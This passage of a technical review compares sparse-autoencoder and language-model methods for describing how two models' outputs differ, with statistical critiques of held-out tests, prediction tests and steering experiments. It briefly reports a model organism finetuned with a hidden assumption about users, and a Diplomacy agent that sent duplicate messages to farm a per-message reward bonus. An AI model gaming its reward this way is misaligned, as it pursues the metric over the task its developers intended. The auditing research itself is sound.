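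A larger test gave the same result. It used 513 prompts, all with the top score, from a pool of almost 20,000. The behaviour was hardly present in the texts, so the failure is weak evidence about which method is better.

The judges were also unreliable on this property. Two packing guides for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. This judge might not have upheld the right hypothesis even if a method had proposed it.

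Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might still expose the difference. In a later attempt, Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language-model agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and follows up on what it finds for up to ten turns. On the same kind of Gemma model organism, the agent also missed the assumption about gender. It reported that the finetuned model formats less, explains less and no longer mentions being an AI in conversations about safety. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real. The Google DeepMind team attributes the miss to the model organism, since training changed much more than the intended behaviour and the side effects were easier to notice. An agent told to look for general differences also has little reason to ask about topics that might reveal the assumption,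 such as wedding clothes.

Access to the model's internals might have helped. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even in the first few tokens of unrelated text, and that researchers can interpret these traces to work out the subject of the training. Finding them requires the activations of both the original and the finetuned model. The SAE pipeline in this comparison uses only Llama's activations, so it had no more access to a hidden assumption than the LLM baseline did.

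### Hypotheses that fail the first check

Before the held-out test, the judge has to accept each hypothesis after checking it against the responses that produced it. The acceptance rate was usually higher for the LLM baseline, and much higher for Gemma.

The similar held-out accuracies are averages over only the hypotheses that passed the first check. The SAE pipeline proposed more hypotheses that the data did not support than the baseline did, but those that passed were about as reliable as the baseline's. For Gemma, the SAE averages cover 15 hypotheses. If the pipeline wrote all forty that it was set to write, only about 38% passed.

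The baseline has two advantages on this check. Its 65% cut-off already removes clusters without a clear direction. It also uses Gemini 2.5 Flash both to propose differences and to judge them, and both tasks involve reading two responses and deciding how they differ, so a mistake Gemini makes in both can survive even on new prompts. The SAE pipeline uses Gemini to label and merge latents, but selects them using counts from Llama's activations. Using a judge from another developer would show how much this overlap helps the baseline.

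Google DeepMind used a different control, having its agent compare a model with itself. Any difference the agent reported was therefore false, and the rate of such reports was generally low. Running both pipelines on two sets of responses from one model would show how many false hypotheses each produces.

### How general the hypotheses are

The methods differ most clearly in abstraction. Kempf and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate every hypothesis and averaged the scores. Across the three comparisons, mean abstraction scores were between 3.8 and 4.3 for the LLM baseline and between 2.4 and 3.5 for the SAE. The gap was widest for Gemma, at 4.17 against 2.71.

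The same three models rated how interesting each hypothesis would be if it were true. Mean ratings ranged from 1.8 to 2.7 across both methods, so the raters found most hypotheses fairly dull. The SAE's hypotheses scored higher on Qwen (2.71 against 2.24), possibly because the raters found harmful advice more interesting when the hypothesis described it as a shortcut or a simple solution.

A higher abstraction score does not make a hypothesis better, as the raters were told. The two hypotheses about Gemini's tables have almost the same accuracy and frequency, and clearly describe the same behaviour. One scores 3.0 because it mentions organising information, and the other scores 1.3 because it mentions pipes and hyphens. The second is less informative to a product manager but easier to test, since a short program can count pipes.

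Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Jiang and colleagues ask for specific properties in their prompts for labelling and merging latents, and the rebuilt pipeline follows their method closely. Asking for the general behaviour behind a group of latents might raise the scores, but it would risk claiming more than the latents support.

Another experiment suggests that working token by token also plays a part. Kempf and colleagues fed the same text to both Gemini versions and looked for positions where the two predicted different next tokens. They scored each position by

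KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies, which are high when a model is unsure, so dividing by them favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. At these positions, the researchers sampled 20 short continuations from each model and asked a language model to describe the differences. The differences it described were mostly in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation, or a heading in place of bold type. These findings were about as low-level as those from the SAE, which this method doesn't use.

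### What can be said for the SAE

Low-level findings can be useful. A developer may well want to know that a new release writes more equations, which a reader who summarises responses in general terms can easily miss. Jiang and colleagues also found that their SAE hypotheses described specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the LLM baselines tended towards broad judgements such as "flawed reasoning". Kempf and colleagues recommend the SAE for changes in tokens and formatting and the language model for changes in length or tone, and they suggest combining the two.

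The other argument for SAEs is cost, especially when researchers compare many models. Lisa Dunlap, the lead author of VibeCheck, is also a co-author of the SAE study. Her doctoral thesis, *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), presents SAEs as a cost-effective common basis for the kinds of analysis that her earlier tools did separately.

Comparing many models also gives the language model more to keep track of. Jiang and colleagues showed it a target model's response alongside those of all nine other models, and asked what the target's response had that none of the others did. This is much harder than comparing two responses, and their SAE had its clearest lead in verification rate and coverage on this task. When they compared two sets of responses, the methods had roughly equal verification rates.

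Each of the three comparisons by Kempf and colleagues is between two models, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Where their designs overlap, both find that a language model's hypotheses hold up about as often as the SAE's, although the SAE's had larger average differences in the earlier study. The improved baseline has not yet been tested on ten models at once. Better clustering and a cut-off for direction might close the gap there too, but they would not reduce the amount of text the language model has to read.

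## The case that a hypothesis must help someone predict

If model A hedges more than model B, knowing this should help someone guess which model wrote a new response. On this view, a hypothesis is confirmed when it improves predictions about cases that weren't used to generate it. Kempf and colleagues ran one such test when they measured held-out accuracy.

In the simplest case, predicting and counting come to the same thing. Suppose a property appears in a share p_A of A's responses and p_B of B's. A reader receives one response, equally likely to come from either model, and guesses A if it has the property and B if it doesn't. The reader is right with probability

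½ + (p_A − p_B)/2

A frequency difference of 13 points gives an accuracy of 56.5%. Grok-4's 46.3-point lead over GPT-5 in offers of further help would give about 73%. Prediction is the harder test when the responses are new, when several hypotheses overlap, or when a person has to apply the hypothesis unaided.

### Hypotheses about clicks, ratings and parties

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed HypotheSAEs, a method for generating such hypotheses, and tested it on human-written texts. The method starts from texts paired with a target variable, such as headlines and the clicks they received. In output diffing, the target variable would be which model wrote the response. Peng and colleagues present this work as one of their two main examples of SAEs succeeding at discovery.

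The researchers train a small SAE, with about a thousand latents, on embeddings of whole texts. They then fit a regression that predicts the target from all the latents at once, with a penalty (the Lasso) that sets most coefficients to zero. They adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain. For each of these, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate the latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and proposes three labels. GPT-4o-mini applies each label to 200 texts, and the researchers keep the label that best matches the latent.

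The final test replaces the SAE with GPT-4o-mini, which reads held-out texts and marks whether each of the 20 descriptions applies. A second regression then predicts the target from these marks. A hypothesis is significant if its coefficient differs from zero at p < 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 hypotheses. Because all 20 descriptions enter the same regression, two descriptions of the same habit divide its predictive effect between them. The hypotheses about Grok-4's closing offers and requests for context, which may overlap, have not been tested this way.

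Three other methods each proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the target and has a language model describe the network's units. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples and then revise them using the cases it got wrong. The table shows how many hypotheses were significant.

| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Yelp reviews (stars) | US Congress speeches (party) | Total of 60 |
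|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Most of this lead seems to come from the SAE. When Movva and colleagues replaced it with other sources of features and kept the rest of the pipeline the same, the best of these variants produced 30 significant hypotheses. But the comparisons did not include the improved LLM baseline from the previous section, and HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses.

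A hypothesis can also predict well but be uninformative. On Yelp reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted ratings slightly better than those from the SAE, but one of its most predictive, that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal overall, nearly restates the low rating. Similarly, "This response sounds like Grok" might predict authorship very well and be just as uninformative.

The researchers therefore had three computational scientists rate the hypotheses for headlines and speeches. Of the 30 significant SAE hypotheses, the raters judged 24 helpful and 29 interpretable, and 23 were both. The next best method, BERTopic, produced 7 that were significant, helpful and interpretable. The researchers also checked whether the hypotheses added anything to earlier findings. All 15 headline hypotheses stayed significant alongside five from a previous study. For the speeches, the researchers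 generated a larger set of 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and 28 of these stayed significant after controlling for 300 phrases that earlier work had linked to one party.

### When a latent predicts but its label doesn't

The same paper includes a short piece of mathematics on how much a label can lose. Let Z be 1 when a latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when its description applies, and let the target Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation score of the description is

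S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|

and S(Z) is the same quantity for the latent. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)}

Precision is how often the latent is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the latent is active. If both are high and the latent is predictive, the description must be predictive too.

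The guarantee is weak at realistic values. Suppose precision and recall are both 84%, in line with the average match the researchers report for their labels, and the latent is active in 10% of texts. Then δ is 0.16/0.9, or about 0.18. Only one of the 15 significant headline hypotheses has a separation score above 0.18. A latent with a score of 0.16 could in principle have a description that predicts nothing. That is the worst case, though, and most descriptions did predict clicks.

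### Predicting which response people prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, came closer to chatbot behaviour by studying pairs of responses from which a person chose the better one. They trained an SAE with only 32 latents on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, then used the latents to predict the choice. Their regression includes the difference in word count, so a latent doesn't seem predictive merely because it is active on longer responses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends this control to any variable the researcher names, and applies it when selecting the latents. Output diffing could control for length in the same way.

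The validation is only partly comparable with the 45 out of 60. The regression uses the latents' values, and a separate check tests whether each label fits its latent. GPT-5-mini marks which response in a held-out pair fits the label better, and the researchers keep the latent if these marks correlate significantly with its values over 300 pairs. With a correction for testing 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 would be significant, so some labels could pass while describing their latents only loosely.

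Across five datasets, 47 latents significantly predicted preferences. Three outside researchers rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. The sparse-autoencoder method found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which relies on prompting a language model.

The latents predicted less well than a finetuned reward model built only for prediction, with an average AUC of 0.672 against 0.766. AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The SAE's advantage is that it provides a description people can read. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, which studies the preferences of language-model judges, also found SAE features much more interpretable than the alternatives.

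For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues compared the latents with people's own explanations of their choices. An LLM judge matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one of the four active latents. It also matched 33.3% to at least one of four randomly chosen inactive latents, so some latent descriptions are broad enough to fit many unrelated explanations.

In a further test, GPT-5-mini applied twelve of the descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Some effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. So a hypothesis that improves predictions for one group of users can make them worse for another.

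### Early or late in training?

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether hypotheses help a reader tell whether a text came from early or late in training. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and make and break alliances. Most of the analysis uses 900 game records from 25 successive batches of one successful training run. The study therefore compares stages of one model's training rather than two released models, but early and late texts play the same role as A's and B's.

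The researchers used Gemma 3 27B as the reader model, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents. They looked for latents whose activity in the agent's own output rose or fell over training. A language model described each candidate and rated how interesting it was from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped those rated below 3, then had a language model group latents that were active in similar contexts and changed in the same direction. They call these groups Meta-Features. One of them combines four latents, including ones for references to Napoleon and aristocratic titles, into the hypothesis that the agent increasingly speaks as an emperor.

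For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every game and then every batch, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 14 hypotheses from the batch summaries.

In the prediction test, an LLM judge receives two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and picks the earlier one. It does this once without the hypothesis and once with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast acted as judges on 50 pairs of excerpts.

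McNemar's test then uses only the answers that the hypothesis changed. It compares b, the number that went from right to wrong, with c, the number that went from wrong to right. If the hypothesis is useless, b and c should be about equal. With 50 answers in total, b = 5 and c = 20, accuracy rises by 30 points, and a split at least as uneven would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. With b = 10 and c = 15, accuracy rises by 10 points, but a split at least as uneven would occur by chance 42% of the time. Yan and colleagues call a hypothesis significant if accuracy improves and p is below 0.05.

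In a user study, three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them: all 14 from the summaries, 20 Meta-Features and 20 single latents drawn at random from 200. They judged, yes or no, whether each hypothesis was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further, and whether they could apply it unambiguously to new examples.

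| Source | Significant in the prediction test | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| LLM summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

The experts liked the LLM summaries best, but the summaries did worst in the prediction test, which is a strong argument against relying on experts' impressions alone. The gap between single latents and LLM summaries is small enough to be chance, but the Meta-Features' lead is too large for that.

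Some of that lead may come from the instructions. The Meta-Features prompt calls for three to five sentences, with quoted phrases, that are specific enough to tell the two classes of text apart, while the summary prompt calls for a concise description. Many of the summary hypotheses are also about strategy, such as proposing pacts while planning to attack. A 250-token excerpt may be too short to reveal that, whereas royal titles are easy to spot in any excerpt.

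### A test that an untrue hypothesis could pass

The method of choosing excerpts is a more serious problem. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, Yan and colleagues took the late excerpt from examples of that behaviour and chose the early excerpt at random. For Meta-Features, they centred the first excerpt on a point where one of the latents was especially active.

Suppose the agent uses royal titles in 5% of excerpts throughout training. The late excerpt always contains a title, because the researchers picked it for that reason, and the early one contains a title 5% of the time. A judge who has read that titles increase will pick the excerpt with a title as the later one, guess if both have one, and be right 97.5% of the time. The opposite hypothesis, that titles become rarer, would do equally well, because the researchers would then pick an early excerpt with a title.

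So a high score is evidence that the description matches the chosen excerpts and that the behaviour is uncommon elsewhere, but not that the behaviour changed. Evidence of change has to come from the correlations with training step, which the researchers calculated before this test. For the imperial persona, keyword counts and embeddings showed a similar rise, though in the same training run.

Choosing both excerpts at random would avoid the problem, and the formula at the start of this section would then apply. If titles rose from 5% to 15% of excerpts, a perfect judge would be right only 55% of the time. For this accuracy to be two standard errors above guessing, a test needs at least 4/d² pairs, where d is the difference written as a fraction. That is 400 pairs for a 10-point difference. With 50 pairs, the difference would have to be about 28 points. Yan and colleagues say they did not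 use the random scheme in their main results because it needs larger samples and because they chose to be consistent with their second user study, where they wanted participants to see relevant examples.

The paper's appendix compares the two schemes. LLM hypotheses raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points under both, while SAE features raised it by 8.0 points under the main scheme and 7.0 under the random one. This suggests the choice made little difference on average. However, the appendix doesn't report how many hypotheses were significant under the random scheme, or whether "features" means single latents or Meta-Features. The five Meta-Features listed in the main results gained between 34 and 53 points, so the average of 8 probably describes a different set. It is unknown whether 90% of Meta-Features would pass with random excerpts.

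Pooling the judges may also inflate the significance rates. All three judges saw the same pairs, and when given the hypothesis they agreed unanimously on 71% of them. Suppose they always agreed, with b = 5 and c = 12 for each judge. One judge's answers would give p = 0.14. Pooling all three would give b = 15 and c = 36, and a test that treats these as independent observations would give p of about 0.005. Yan and colleagues interpret the agreement as a sign of a genuine shared signal, but judges who follow the same hypothesis will tend to agree even if it is wrong.

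### People on the same task

In the second user study, 32 volunteers judged which of two excerpts came later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. They gave 277 answers in all. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time. The table lists all 18 hypotheses in shortened form.

| The agent... | Source | Over training | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
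| Claims territory as "mine" or "yours" | SAE | Rises | 100% | +52 |
| Concentrates on attacking Germany | LLM | Rises | 89% | +41 |
| Speaks as an emperor or monarch | SAE | Rises | 83% | +35 |
| Issues ultimatums | SAE | Rises | 80% | +32 |
| Builds coalitions against a shared enemy | SAE | Rises | 75% | +27 |
| Analyses other players' incentives | SAE | Rises | 71% | +23 |
| Asserts military strength | SAE | Rises | 62% | +15 |
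| Reflects on its own manipulation | SAE | Rises | 60% | +12 |
| Proposes explicit exchanges | SAE | Rises | 46% | −2 |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | Rises | 33% | −15 |
| Takes an aggressive tone | LLM | Rises | 33% | −15 |
| Produces corrupted text | SAE | Rises | 29% | −19 |
| Runs into tool and environment errors | SAE | Falls | 25% | −23 |
| Hides planned attacks behind diplomacy | LLM | Rises | 25% | −23 |
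| Takes risky opening moves | LLM | Rises | 22% | −26 |
| Writes in foreign languages | SAE | Rises | 20% | −28 |
| Loses early in the game | LLM | Falls | 20% | −28 |
| Struggles to submit orders | LLM | Falls | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the twelve SAE hypotheses and one of the six LLM hypotheses helped. The simple average of the accuracies is 57% for the SAE hypotheses, 32% for the LLM ones and 48.5% for all 18, so overall the hypotheses were no better than having none. Yan and colleagues conclude that even features that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless to humans".

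There are too few data to support this conclusion for any single hypothesis. If about half of the 277 answers came from the round without hypotheses, each hypothesis received about eight. Someone guessing eight times would score 25% or lower, or 75% or higher, 29% of the time. The changes are also all measured against the same 48% baseline, although the design gave each set of excerpts its own. A hypothesis that happened to come with difficult excerpts would therefore look harmful.

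The three hypotheses about behaviours that become rarer were all among the six worst. Volunteers may have chosen the excerpt that contained the behaviour as the later one, which is wrong when the behaviour declines. If so, the wording or layout of the task misled them, and the hypotheses could still be true. The result for foreign languages has another explanation, which is that several of the pairs volunteers saw contained no foreign language. The LLM judges gained 34 points from the same hypothesis.

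### Using the hypotheses to play better

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They added ten behaviours, with three example messages for each, to the system prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as a 14.2% gain.

The paper describes 20 games, ten with the addition and ten without, and reports t = 2.91 and p = 0.006. With the standard deviations it gives (8.06 and 2.24), ten games on each side would produce a t of about 2.06 and a p slightly above 0.05. The reported t fits twenty games on each side. Either the description or the calculation seems to be wrong, and the evidence is much weaker if there were only ten games on each side.

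The cause of the gain is also unclear. The researchers say the ten behaviours came from Meta-Features, but two of them, focusing on Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses from the LLM summaries. The researchers did not test a control prompt with ten other pieces of advice and thirty other messages, so any reasonable coaching might have helped as much.

A higher score would not confirm that a behaviour increased during training, because agents also learn habits that don't help them win. The reward included a small bonus for each message, and the trained agent began to send duplicates. It later also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The researchers confirmed both habits by searching the text for repeated entries, without using a judge.

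## The case that only an intervention confirms a hypothesis

A hypothesis can predict which model wrote a response and still be based on a mislabelled latent. Suppose a latent labelled "caution" actually activates on the word "however", which cautious responses often contain. The hypothesis is that model A is more cautious than model B. This is true, so it passes when a judge counts cautious responses and when a reader uses it to guess which model wrote a response. On the view in this section, the label is justified only if turning the latent up makes a model write more cautiously and turning it down makes it write less cautiously.

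*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether a latent tends to be active when a model refuses a request. The middle level covers interventions, which test whether changing the latent changes how often the model refuses. The highest level covers counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the latent had been higher. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. A label that correctly predicts when a latent is active is evidence only of an association.

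Joshi and colleagues also argue that an intervention supports only limited conclusions. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, researchers can conclude that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

### How a steering test works

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. Let h be the activation vector for one token at the SAE's layer, and let d be the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The researcher replaces h with

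h′ = h + αd

and the model continues its computation from h′. A positive α adds more of the latent's direction, and a negative α removes some.

The effect of a given α depends on the length of h. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. An α of 10 would hardly disturb Qwen's vector, but it is more than a quarter of the average length of Llama's.

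To test a latent for hedging, a researcher fixes a set of prompts in advance and generates several responses to each prompt at every value of α. The researcher then shuffles the responses, hides their α values, and has a judge grade them with the same rubric used to compare A and B. Finally, the researcher plots the share of hedged responses against α.

The unsteered model gives the baseline for this curve, but the comparison also needs a random direction of equal length. Any large push can disturb a model's writing, which may change how many hedges it contains. A random direction is not enough by itself, because it may disturb the text less than a latent does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that turning down a latent in Llama cut the variety of words in answers to practical requests to 27% of normal, while random directions of similar strength left it at 90%. A latent unrelated to hedging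 is therefore a useful further control, since it shows what pushing along any SAE direction does.

The researcher must also check that the steered text still makes sense. Common automatic checks flag very short outputs or a word repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the model recycled whole phrases, cutting word variety to a third of normal, yet these checks flagged no responses. Measuring the text's probability under the unsteered model doesn't solve this, because recycled phrases are predictable and score well, while a real change of style scores badly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend measuring word variety directly.

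Several responses to one prompt also provide less evidence than the same number of responses to different prompts. For a rate of 87.5% in 96 responses, the usual 95% interval runs from 79% to 93%. The responses came from only eight prompts, and an interval that accounts for this runs from 77% to 97%.

### When a label describes the texts but not the effect

Much as in output diffing, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen first compared answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, with answers to practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe. They ranked latents by how much more active each was on introspective answers with a characteristic vocabulary, and labelled each latent from the texts that activated it most. They then steered the models over a range of strengths.

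One Qwen latent was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions. The researchers steered this latent while the model answered eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 responses to each.

| α | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
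| Flagged as broken by the common checks | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

If the label described the latent's effect, adding more of the latent should have kept disclaimers common. At a steering strength of +500, disclaimers became much rarer, and the model wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. But only 12 of the 96 responses at this strength had a normal variety of words and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Much of the drop in disclaimers may therefore come from damage to the text.

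The evidence from Gemma is cleaner. Turning down a latent with a similar label (α = −200) reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of 36 responses. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and word variety stayed at 98% of normal. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, which was incomplete more than wrong. A judge scoring only disclaimers would have confirmed the label and missed the larger change in voice.

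Two other Qwen latents show why it helps to test many strengths. For one about humans creating art, the share of responses with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500. For one about metaphysical questions, the share fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of those responses were repeated words or nonsense, so the drop is weak evidence that this label, too, names the wrong effect.

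Nobody knows how often labels mislead in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied an automatic rule to 50 Qwen latents, using 12,000 responses. It flagged one latent, which they rejected after reading the texts. They give no estimate because the rule also failed to flag the disclaimer latent, and because Qwen's text degrades at the intervention strengths needed to change its style.

Another of their findings matters for output diffing because the pipeline merges several latents into one hypothesis. In Qwen, turning down any one of three latents (for philosophy, disclaimers and wonder) left recipes and car instructions intact. Turning down all three at once replaced the content of some responses with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" where a recipe should give an ingredient's details. This happened in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions of similar strength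 and none of 360 with five other sets of three latents. A researcher who steers latents one at a time could miss their combined effect.

Adding several directions also makes the combined vector longer. The three Qwen directions, each at a strength of 500, add up to a vector with a length of about 955. Turning down a single Llama latent at the same total strength as a group of three did roughly as much damage as turning down the group. A fair comparison between one latent and several has to keep the total length equal.

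### Changing the text instead of the activations

Steering tests how a latent affects what a model writes. In output diffing, the reader model's latents only detect properties of finished text, so a more direct test is to edit the text and check whether the latent still activates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to latents that seem to represent reasoning.

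They collected texts with step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web texts, and took each latent's maximum value in each text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept as candidates the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text. They measured separation by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For their three main models, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference.

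Ma and colleagues then found the words on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active, depending on the combination. That range includes candidates with an effect size (d) of only 0.2, which is small, and is based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. Adding up their counts for the three main models gives a more cautious estimate, with 44% of candidates having a d of at least 0.8 and 26% showing no clear response.

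Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples for 248 of the latents that had not responded. It proposed what each latent detects, then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it. It also reworded texts that contained reasoning, keeping the argument, to try to make the latent inactive. No latent passed, and many were active on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This test is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind and could adjust its guesses as it went. A latent with occasional exceptions may fail it and still be useful for comparing thousands of responses. The result shows that none of these latents tracks reasoning reliably, but a latent doesn't have to be that reliable to support a hypothesis in output diffing.

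Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour surface cues. They model a reasoning text's activations as

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over many other directions. The SAE must represent h under the usual sparsity penalty λ. Suppose that the cue has size 1, and that the reasoning also has total size 1 but spreads evenly over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. In their simplified model, the best sparse code reduces every entry by λ/2 and sets it to zero if nothing is left. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a value of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning entries vanish. Ma and colleagues present this as a motivation for their experiments, since real SAEs learn their directions in a more complicated way.

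The risk that a latent tracks only surface form depends on the hypothesis. If the claim is that a model uses more tables, the surface form is the property itself. Caution has typical words such as "might", but a writer can also be cautious by claiming less. To check whether a latent tracks caution or only the typical words, a researcher could remove the hedging words from some of A's cautious responses, rewriting them so they stay cautious, and add hedging words to confident responses.

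Ma and colleagues also steered each of the three top latents in Gemma-3-12B and measured accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that steering garbled the answers.

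They also object to relying on such tests because steering can succeed with a latent whose label is wrong. A latent for the word "wait", for example, could make a model write "wait" more often, which might change its style and even its accuracy, although the latent doesn't represent reflection. In the caution example, adding "however" to every paragraph might satisfy a lenient judge.

### Why steering often fails

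A failed steering test would be strong evidence against a label if latents with correct labels usually steered well, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with simpler ways to make a model include a concept in its responses. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they steered the model on ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths, using half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to test it.

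A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting the tested model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average, while SAE steering scored 0.165. Stronger steering made the tested model follow instructions less well with every steering method tested.

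Wu and colleagues also chose latents by how well they detected each concept in labelled examples. This raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score was slightly lower, at 0.157. Latents chosen for detecting a concept were therefore no better at producing it. Output diffing also uses a detection criterion, since it selects latents by differences in how often they are active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, selecting latents only by their statistical association with a behaviour does not find the best ones for steering.

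Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing two roles. Some latents mainly reflect the text the model has read, others mainly affect the words it writes next, and few do both. One Gemma latent was active on the word "primary", but strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The texts that activated another latent had little to do with hair, yet steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

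The researchers find latents of the second kind by calculating an output score. They use the model's weights to identify the words that each latent's direction makes more likely. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measure how probable those words become. The next table compares results for Gemma-2-9B on the AxBench concepts.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
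|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a form of finetuning (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection helps, but it explains only part of the improvement over AxBench. At layer 31, Arad and colleagues got about three quarters of the gain when they repeated the experiment without selection. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be the reason. The last row also averages only over latents that passed the filter, so it is evidence about latents that steer well, not SAE latents in general.

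In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute more of the problem to poor labels. They labelled latents with the tags that people give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, matching each latent to the tag that best fitted its activity and keeping the 50 best matches. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA on AxBench but remained below prompting. Removing the output score from their selection made little difference, so latents chosen for a close match between activity and label often did cause what the label described. Their labels are topics, such as baseball, and it is less clear that the result extends to habits such as caution.

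The steering method may also be too crude. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. The formula h + αd adds the same amount at every token. When they trained a steering method to vary the amount by token, it compared well with prompting on AxBench. Adding a constant amount might therefore fail to produce hedging even along a direction the model uses for it.

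Some latents need stronger steering than the researcher tries. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that did not respond within the tested range varied from 2.7% at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at another. A negative result from a layer like the second is weak evidence against any one latent's label.

### Whose activations the researcher can change

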